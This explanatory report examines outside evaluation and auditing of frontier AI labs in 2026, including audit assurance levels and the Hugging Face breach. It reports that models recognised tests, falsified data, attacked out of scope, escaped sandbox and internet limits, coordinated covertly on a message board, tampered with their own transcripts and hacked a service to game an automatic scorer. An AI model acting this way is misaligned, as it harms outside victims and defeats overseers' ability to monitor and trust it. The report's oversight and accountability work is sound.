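A model may behave differently if it realises that it is being tested. Apollo searched Astra's chain of thought for signs that it recognised tests. At one high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At its maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Apollo also found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognised tests so often and the testing period was so short.

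Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew nothing was real, the 29.2% would mean much less. AISI doesn't yet know how much this mattered, but it notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

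OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by having Astra continue more than 54,000 real tasks from its employees' coding work. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is sensible, but it misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down. UK AISI found that Astra could follow instructions about the form of its chain of thought in 93% of samples, up from 48% for Sol, and could solve much harder maths problems without writing any reasoning. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model hasn't recognised one.

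Better disguises may not help for long. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely) had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Ceilings, consent and changing versions

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest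 cybersecurity simulation*.

The result has caveats because a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network also had no security team responding to the attack and that some standard Windows protections were off. Even so, AISI can no longer use the test to tell whether the next model is better at breaking in, except by how quickly and cheaply it succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI will need a harder test, and it may not have another five months to build one.

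Some tests are still hard enough to measure further improvement. Irregular tested Astra on 226 tasks that involved attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category.

Testers need a lab's consent to access its models, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges OpenAI's "commitment to testing and security" and links it to how deeply Irregular could evaluate the model. The thanks may be deserved, and METR's published caveats show that a tester can be frank under these conditions. But readers can't tell whether a tester would have written differently if it didn't need the lab's permission to test the next model.

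The model that people use may also differ from the one that outsiders tested. SecureBio's main scores come from a pre-release version of Astra, and OpenAI notes that models can change after launch. The products that run on a model also change. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Tests from before the September launch can't establish how Astra behaves in these agents. A lab's engineers may also have used a model for weeks before an outside tester receives it.

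### What a good result leaves open

A tester can find that a model lacks a dangerous ability without learning whether the lab checked for it before its own staff started using the model, whether anyone objected, or who approved the release.

In its report on Sol, METR saw the model's bad behaviour as partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and reported it to METR. It also praised the company's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". Weeks later, in July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and the company then acknowledged a gap in its monitoring. METR, which went on to investigate the breach, may have been right about the monitoring it knew of. But it could not have discovered the gap by testing Sol, because the gap was in OpenAI's choice of which runs to monitor.

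METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. METR says that to check for this, an outsider would need deep access to the lab's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

### When outside and internal results differ

Comparing outside results with the lab's own gives some indirect evidence about the lab. The comparison works best when both sides run the same test. OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI reports a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct, which implies about 60% on the questions Astra answered. SecureBio, which leaves out refusals, reports 57.8%. The versions may have differed slightly, but the scores are close enough to suggest that OpenAI ran and reported this test properly.

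A lab has more time, more computing power and better knowledge of its model than outsiders do, so it's usually no cause for suspicion if the lab finds a stronger ability. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI let Astra search the web and use up to 64 assistant agents, and rated it Critical after its own experts' trials. Given a lab's advantages, it would be much more worrying if outsiders found an ability that the lab hadn't reported. The lab might have tested carelessly or left out a result, and its test logs would show which.

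The most important mismatch in the test results for Astra is over whether it stays within limits. OpenAI's tests, including the one with planted targets, suggest that it does so better than Sol, but in UK AISI's simulation, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI's test offered two tempting targets close to the assigned task, while AISI's offered what looked like the open internet. Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone without learning a general rule about staying in scope. Another possible explanation is that AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks, so a weaker model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it was. Transcripts of Sol's unsuccessful attempts would help distinguish these explanations.

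OpenAI disclosed both findings in the same system card, but the opening summary includes the claim that Astra is better aligned, while AISI's result appears much further down. The card doesn't show whether the people who approved the release discussed the conflict between the findings, or what they would have considered a reason to delay it. The Safety Advisory Group's records might show this, but none of these testers reported receiving them.

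## Auditors and evaluators with access inside the company

An outside tester can find out how a model behaves, but to learn how a lab decided to release it, someone has to read the lab's records and question its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside assessment of the labs, describes in detail how this could work. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before he launched AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Several of his co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which labs already turn to for such work.

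### How an audit would run

The auditor and the company first agree on a scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends covering the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still mislead readers about the company's overall safety. A lab may have tight controls on its main product but weak ones on an internal model with wider permissions. Or it may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the safeguards.

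The auditor also needs a standard to judge the company against. This could be the law, good industry practice, or the company's own safety framework, though a vague framework is easy to meet.

Next, the auditor requests evidence. For an audit of release decisions, this would include release checklists, minutes, test logs, incident reports and records of how much computing power each project used. Nobody can read all of it, so the auditor picks a sample of decisions and follows each one through the files. They check what the rule required, who received the test results, when that person signed, and whether staff tested the same model that the company released. They also repeat some of the tests.

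Interviews with staff from several departments show how the company makes decisions in practice. An engineer might mention that approvals usually arrive after the work has started.

The company then sees the draft findings. It can correct factual errors and promise fixes, but it shouldn't be able to influence the conclusions. If it refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor count the refusal against the company, as auditors in other fields do.

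Finally, the auditor signs a report that sets out the audit's scope, reasoning and conclusions, and how confident readers can be in them. The board, executives and sometimes a regulator get the full text, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The report should also list the conditions that would invalidate its conclusions, since a new tool or a looser filter can make a finding obsolete within days.

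### Testing one claim with a sample

In a hypothetical case, a lab claims that it approved every high-risk training run in advance, and its list for the past year contains 200 such runs. An auditor picks 30 at random and finds a timely approval for each. Even if 10 of the 200 runs had gone ahead without approval, a sample of 30 would miss all of them about one time in five.

If *d* of the 200 runs lacked approval, a random sample of *n* runs misses them all with probability C(200 − *d*, *n*) / C(200, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The last column below gives the largest *d* for which that probability is above 5%.

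| Runs sampled | Chance of finding a violation if 1 run lacked approval | If 5 did | If 10 did | Unapproved runs that a clean sample can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15% | 56% | 81% | Up to 17 |
| 60 | 30% | 84% | 97% | Up to 8 |
| 100 | 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Up to 4 |
| 190 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | None |

One unapproved run disproves the claim that every run was approved before it started, while a sample with no violations only limits how many there could be. If one of 200 runs is a violation, an auditor has to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it, and might as well check them all. That should be feasible, because comparing the time of an approval with the time a run started takes only a few minutes. Sampling makes more sense for slower work, such as reading the evidence the approvers had and asking them why they found it sufficient.

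If one of the 30 runs lacked approval, the best estimate would be about seven unapproved runs across the year, though the real number could be as low as one or higher than 20. The auditor would then want to know why the approval was missing, because filing a form a day late is very different from a manager starting a run over the safety team's objections.

These figures hold only if the auditor draws the sample, and they cover only the runs on the lab's list. Suppose the lab's computing records show 5,000 training jobs that year, and staff wrongly left 20 high-risk ones off the list. Checking all 200 listed runs would reveal none of the missing ones. A random check of 100 of the other 4,800 jobs would have about a one-in-three chance of finding any. The auditor would do better to start with the largest unlisted jobs, although a targeted search can't be used to estimate how many of the remaining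 jobs are high-risk.

The auditor also has to settle what counts as a high-risk run and what counts as an approval. The team that wants to start a run may be the one that decides whether it is high-risk. If engineers change the training rewards halfway through, the original approval may no longer count. An auditor who accepted the lab's definitions could truthfully report that all 200 high-risk runs were approved and still miss the runs that matter. OpenAI's monitoring gap before the Hugging Face breach similarly involved runs that the company had not considered among the most dangerous.

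### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to what the auditor can conclude.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion the auditor could sign | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Practice that differs from the documents; abilities that take more skill to draw out; any concealment |
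| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The lab's test results hold up on repetition, and staff followed the release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The lab carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
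| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | The lab kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor relies on evidence they gathered directly but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 auditor could therefore check all 200 approvals in the example above but couldn't rule out an undisclosed 201st run. Ruling that out would require AAL-3 and a reliable account of all the lab's computing power.

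The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are small for companies that, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, seek trillion-dollar valuations.

In January 2026 the paper placed the best existing practice at AAL-1 and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. Its timeline now looks optimistic. It projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

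### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's written arguments that its models are safe enough. The reviews are based partly on confidential material. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the more detailed *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. "Sabotage" here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

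Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its Opus 4.6 report on 11 February 2026. METR also received a draft of the company's internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. It sent Anthropic its criticism on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on 12 March.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version of its report, saying that four of the redactions protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR thought all five were reasonable overall, although one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information, and Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. METR's review of the redactions was useful because ordinary readers cannot judge them.

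METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomy was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

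Private access also revealed flaws in the work behind the report. Anthropic's scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them, which staff then checked by hand. One of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. Learning this made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

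After the revisions, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, plus one that Anthropic had already resolved in private answers. Most of these concerned Anthropic's reasoning, such as not specifying clearly which capabilities sabotage would require. The review improved the written case, but it's less clear whether it changed any safeguards. One change METR recommended was to extend monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly all use.

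The review also came too late to affect the release. METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of a later Anthropic risk report that deals with models automating research. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

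These reviews are the best public evidence of what confidential access can add. But METR worked from documents and Anthropic's answers, and its list of non-public evidence doesn't include any logs or decisions METR sampled itself. It could judge whether Anthropic's argument was sound, but it couldn't verify that staff had done everything the argument assumed.

METR has also assessed several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier work. METR found that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (AI systems running outside the company's control) but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

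### The September pledges and the first appointments

In September 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Reuters reported that the accord contains no rules for how these reviews should work. Because the accord says "or",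 a signatory could hire someone to test one safeguard and never let anyone audit its decisions.

Two of the six signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have since named outsiders. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In early October they were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If Faculty counts as a new firm, this arrangement falls far short of "without editorial control".

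OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, and linked the programme to its commitments under the accord. Two of the groups published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
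| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyses the inside of models during training, to monitor and debug them | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

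The assessors will see more than the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra did. Transluce, for example, gets a large number of transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, some safety case documentation and at least one internal-only model. But Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI has responded to such criticism by saying that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, Boise State Public Radio reported.

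A bigger problem is that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out. They all study models or how OpenAI tests and monitors them. The closest thing to an exception is a follow-up with Transluce in early 2027, for which OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect its release decisions. For now, nobody in the programme is assigned to check training runs against a list of approvals.

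### Who selects, pays, dismisses and silences the auditor

Even an honest auditor may soften a finding if the company can end the relationship.

So far the labs have selected all their own evaluators. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle a company's most valuable secrets. But if Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, it can appeal only to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

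OpenAI and Anthropic fund their outside evaluators differently. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund themselves, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture also announced a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess, and Accenture seems to fail that test. A harsh report could cost it much more than the evaluation fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let labs pay their auditors at the lower levels but would require another source of funding from AAL-3 upwards.

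When contracts last only a few weeks or months, a lab hardly needs a formal power to dismiss evaluators, because it can decline to renew. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and the details are still open, so it may be writing its first report while negotiating its next engagement. There is some evidence that this kind of pressure affects what evaluators write. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's cooperation, told readers that the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

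Labs can also restrict what an auditor publishes. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it only had METR reword one minor point. METR wants to limit this power to redactions. Transluce's terms with OpenAI are better in some ways, because Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive a complete version of Transluce's report. This matters most for internal-only models, because the public will get no results for them but Congress could ask for the report.

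Labs can also limit what their staff tell evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, the firings may make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell evaluators. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

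Having the government assign auditors would remove several of these pressures. An agency could choose each lab's auditor from an accredited list, pay them from a fee on all labs and fix their term in advance. The lab could complain about its auditor but not replace them. The agency could still put pressure on the auditor, so the auditor's right to publish would have to be protected from the government too. Congress is already considering compulsory audits of the largest developers in the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which its co-sponsor Lori Trahan describes in *What They're Saying*.

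### Objections to access

The labs' main worry is that evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals. According to Reuters' sources, the proposed protections include having lab employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time. But staff are unlikely to speak freely in front of a company observer, and a ban on working at two labs at once could prevent comparisons like METR's four-company report.

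Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and often solve it with "clean rooms", where a few people with no role in business decisions read the confidential files. METR's experience with the five redactions also suggests a reviewer can protect secrets and still publish a useful report. This won't always work, because details of how a lab trains a model can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging its risk.

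Theft of model weights is a more serious danger, but auditors rarely need a copy. They can work at the lab on a monitored company computer, and they don't need the model at all to check whether someone approved a training run. For tests that require the model, secure computing methods could hide the lab's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the lab. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

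The shortage of qualified auditors is a harder problem. The labs depend on a handful of small groups that also test new models and investigate incidents. A lead auditor could hire specialists in biology or security, and ordinary auditors could do much of the work on records, since comparing approvals with start times takes no knowledge of machine learning. Large consulting firms have plenty of staff but are more likely to have other business with the labs.

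Critics also point out that there is no agreed standard. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum operating conditions for evaluators, called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document how it worked. But AEF-1 covers the conditions of an assessment, and an auditor also needs to know what counts as a safe lab. The science of judging that is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested.

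The lack of a settled science of AI evaluation is a strong objection to certifying that a lab's safeguards work, but a weak one to checking whether the lab did what it promised. An auditor doesn't need that science to establish, for example, that staff approved a run on a certain date. Audits could therefore start with such claims. A separate technical review would have to judge whether the lab's thresholds are set appropriately, and auditors and standards are scarcest for that work.

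## What came out after the incidents of 2026

An incident can expose a weakness that no reviewer had thought to look for. It also makes a lab reconstruct what its staff saw, whom they told and why the work continued, which outsiders rarely learn otherwise. The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. The agents running on these models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, left each other messages on an internal OpenAI service, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

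On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack.

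### Warnings inside OpenAI

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and stopped it. On 16 July, it announced that an AI agent had compromised its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether any of its data was affected. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

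OpenAI's staff learned of the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On 19 July an alert led them to suspicious activity in the company's network. The next day they found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored on an outside platform. They asked Hugging Face to cancel these, and learned that it had already cancelled some because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail.

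But people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier. The company's two documents describe four occasions on which staff noticed something.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The observation did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage | Training, during which agents went on using the board |
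| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test | Agents' control of the internal service, until it crashed on 4 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken over the crashed service as administrators | Responders took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes in | Hacking tests, from 7 July; agents were back on the internet by 8 July |
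| 19 July | Someone or something was misusing internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day | Some use of the same family of research models, until 29 July |

The advice of 27 June is probably the most revealing entry. Responders had already worked out that agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, which is roughly how the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. In its account of that day, OpenAI gives no reason for letting the test continue. A hacking test is meant to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the staff on call may have thought the activity was normal. The episode takes up three sentences in the body of the technical report and is missing from the report's table of key events and the timeline in the summary.

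OpenAI also says that the leaders who dealt with the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board. One team had known about it since May, and responders had identified it eight days earlier. The company had detected the problem, but the information had not reached the people who decided whether testing could resume, so better detection would not have solved this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

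It isn't clear that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI is now adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan, covering which behaviour staff must escalate and who can order a pause. That suggests the old plan didn't answer these questions. If so, an auditor checking in late June whether staff were following the plan might have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the plan's design.

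OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This new procedure is easier to check, because an auditor could compare the times of alerts with the times of shutdowns. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that's true, alerts help only if the people who receive them stop the test, which they didn't do on 27 June.

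### What OpenAI showed the outside investigators

Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and how they reasoned. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, OpenAI's own investigation and the changes it planned. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's network.

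The investigation therefore covered the period that included the 27 June decision, but its questions did not cover the decision itself. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims. The public account of who knew what at OpenAI comes from the company itself. OpenAI had hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but they were working for OpenAI and its lawyers.

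The investigators got much more on the agents' behaviour, although it took time. At first they had about 80 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for more and received another 200. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set. Because assembling the data would take a long time, OpenAI preferred to publish sooner and have the report describe the gaps.

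The investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. In a last check, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and found the likely author of 99.

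The extra data changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. This happened in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, mostly as small and obvious tests. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have published without knowing about it. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have declined.

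Another weakness was that AI agents did most of the reading, because some transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. The investigators caught several errors in the analysis and could not rule out that Sol had misled them. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, but they did interview nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

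OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. A statement at the top says that the text notes every removal important to the conclusions. The noted removals include some details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which would help show whether similar models are still in use inside the company. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100.

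Forlini also noticed that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact instructions that researchers gave the agents. The report is almost entirely prose, while Hugging Face's post-mortem, which came out about four weeks earlier, contains code and other evidence from Hugging Face's systems.

The outside investigation was still useful because it corrected the most common explanation of the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of meeting on the message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak, around 60 were mainly trying to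 learn how the scorer worked and roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work, although the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not alone remove the main motive for the attack.

METR wants future investigations to also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

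### How long disclosure took

Other cases became public in the weeks after the breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent was looking for answers during a test and saw no personal health records, though it did reach non-public statistics. The company learned of this in August while reviewing past training incidents. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September.

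Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that it had had an incident in May. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India covered two further OpenAI disclosures. A dash in the table means that these accounts don't give the date.

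| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When victims or authorities were told | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: agents probe US government sites | Summer | — | — | By 25 September | OpenAI |
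| OpenAI: agent gets around network limits and contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | — | — | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: fourth case | — | — | — | About 9 September | Anthropic |
| Google | May | — | — | September | The press, then Google |

Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. That explanation includes no event dates or information about who was affected, so it can't be compared with the cases above.

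The missing dates, marked with dashes, limit what outsiders can assess. Outsiders can usually tell how long an incident stayed out of the news, but they need two more dates to judge how the lab behaved. Only the Hugging Face and Medicare cases have a date, or at least a month, in every column.

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and the email. For at least the first six weeks, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. It then waited between 10 and 40 days to tell anyone in Australia, depending on when in August it found out. The public waited about two more weeks, and the Australian government shares responsibility for that delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

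Several bills would impose a reporting deadline, which could shorten the time between a lab discovering an incident and sending an email about it, but not the weeks before anyone at the lab looked. To shorten those weeks, a law would have to require labs to keep records of what their agents do and search the records regularly.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face much faster than it notified Medicare. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long. Medicare suspected nothing, and OpenAI took weeks to tell it. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and in August OpenAI was also working through a huge backlog of records. On 28 July, in an update to its first statement on the breach (2026), it had promised to keep notifying the owners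 of affected services directly.

### What voluntary reporting can and can't provide

Every case in the table, including those from April, May and June, became public on or after 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. The labs may have kept quiet until the subject became unavoidable, or the breach may have prompted them to search old records and find incidents they hadn't known about. OpenAI says it found the Medicare case through such a search. Records of when staff first saw each incident would distinguish the two explanations, but the labs have not published them for most of these cases.

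In the labs' favour, they revealed several of these incidents themselves, and the table would be much shorter if they hadn't looked for problems and disclosed them. Anthropic announced its own breaches. OpenAI disclosed the warnings its staff had missed, including the damaging detail about 27 June, and on 28 July it added that agents had used exposed logins for accounts on four other services during the attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the Australian hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if his company hadn't sent the email.

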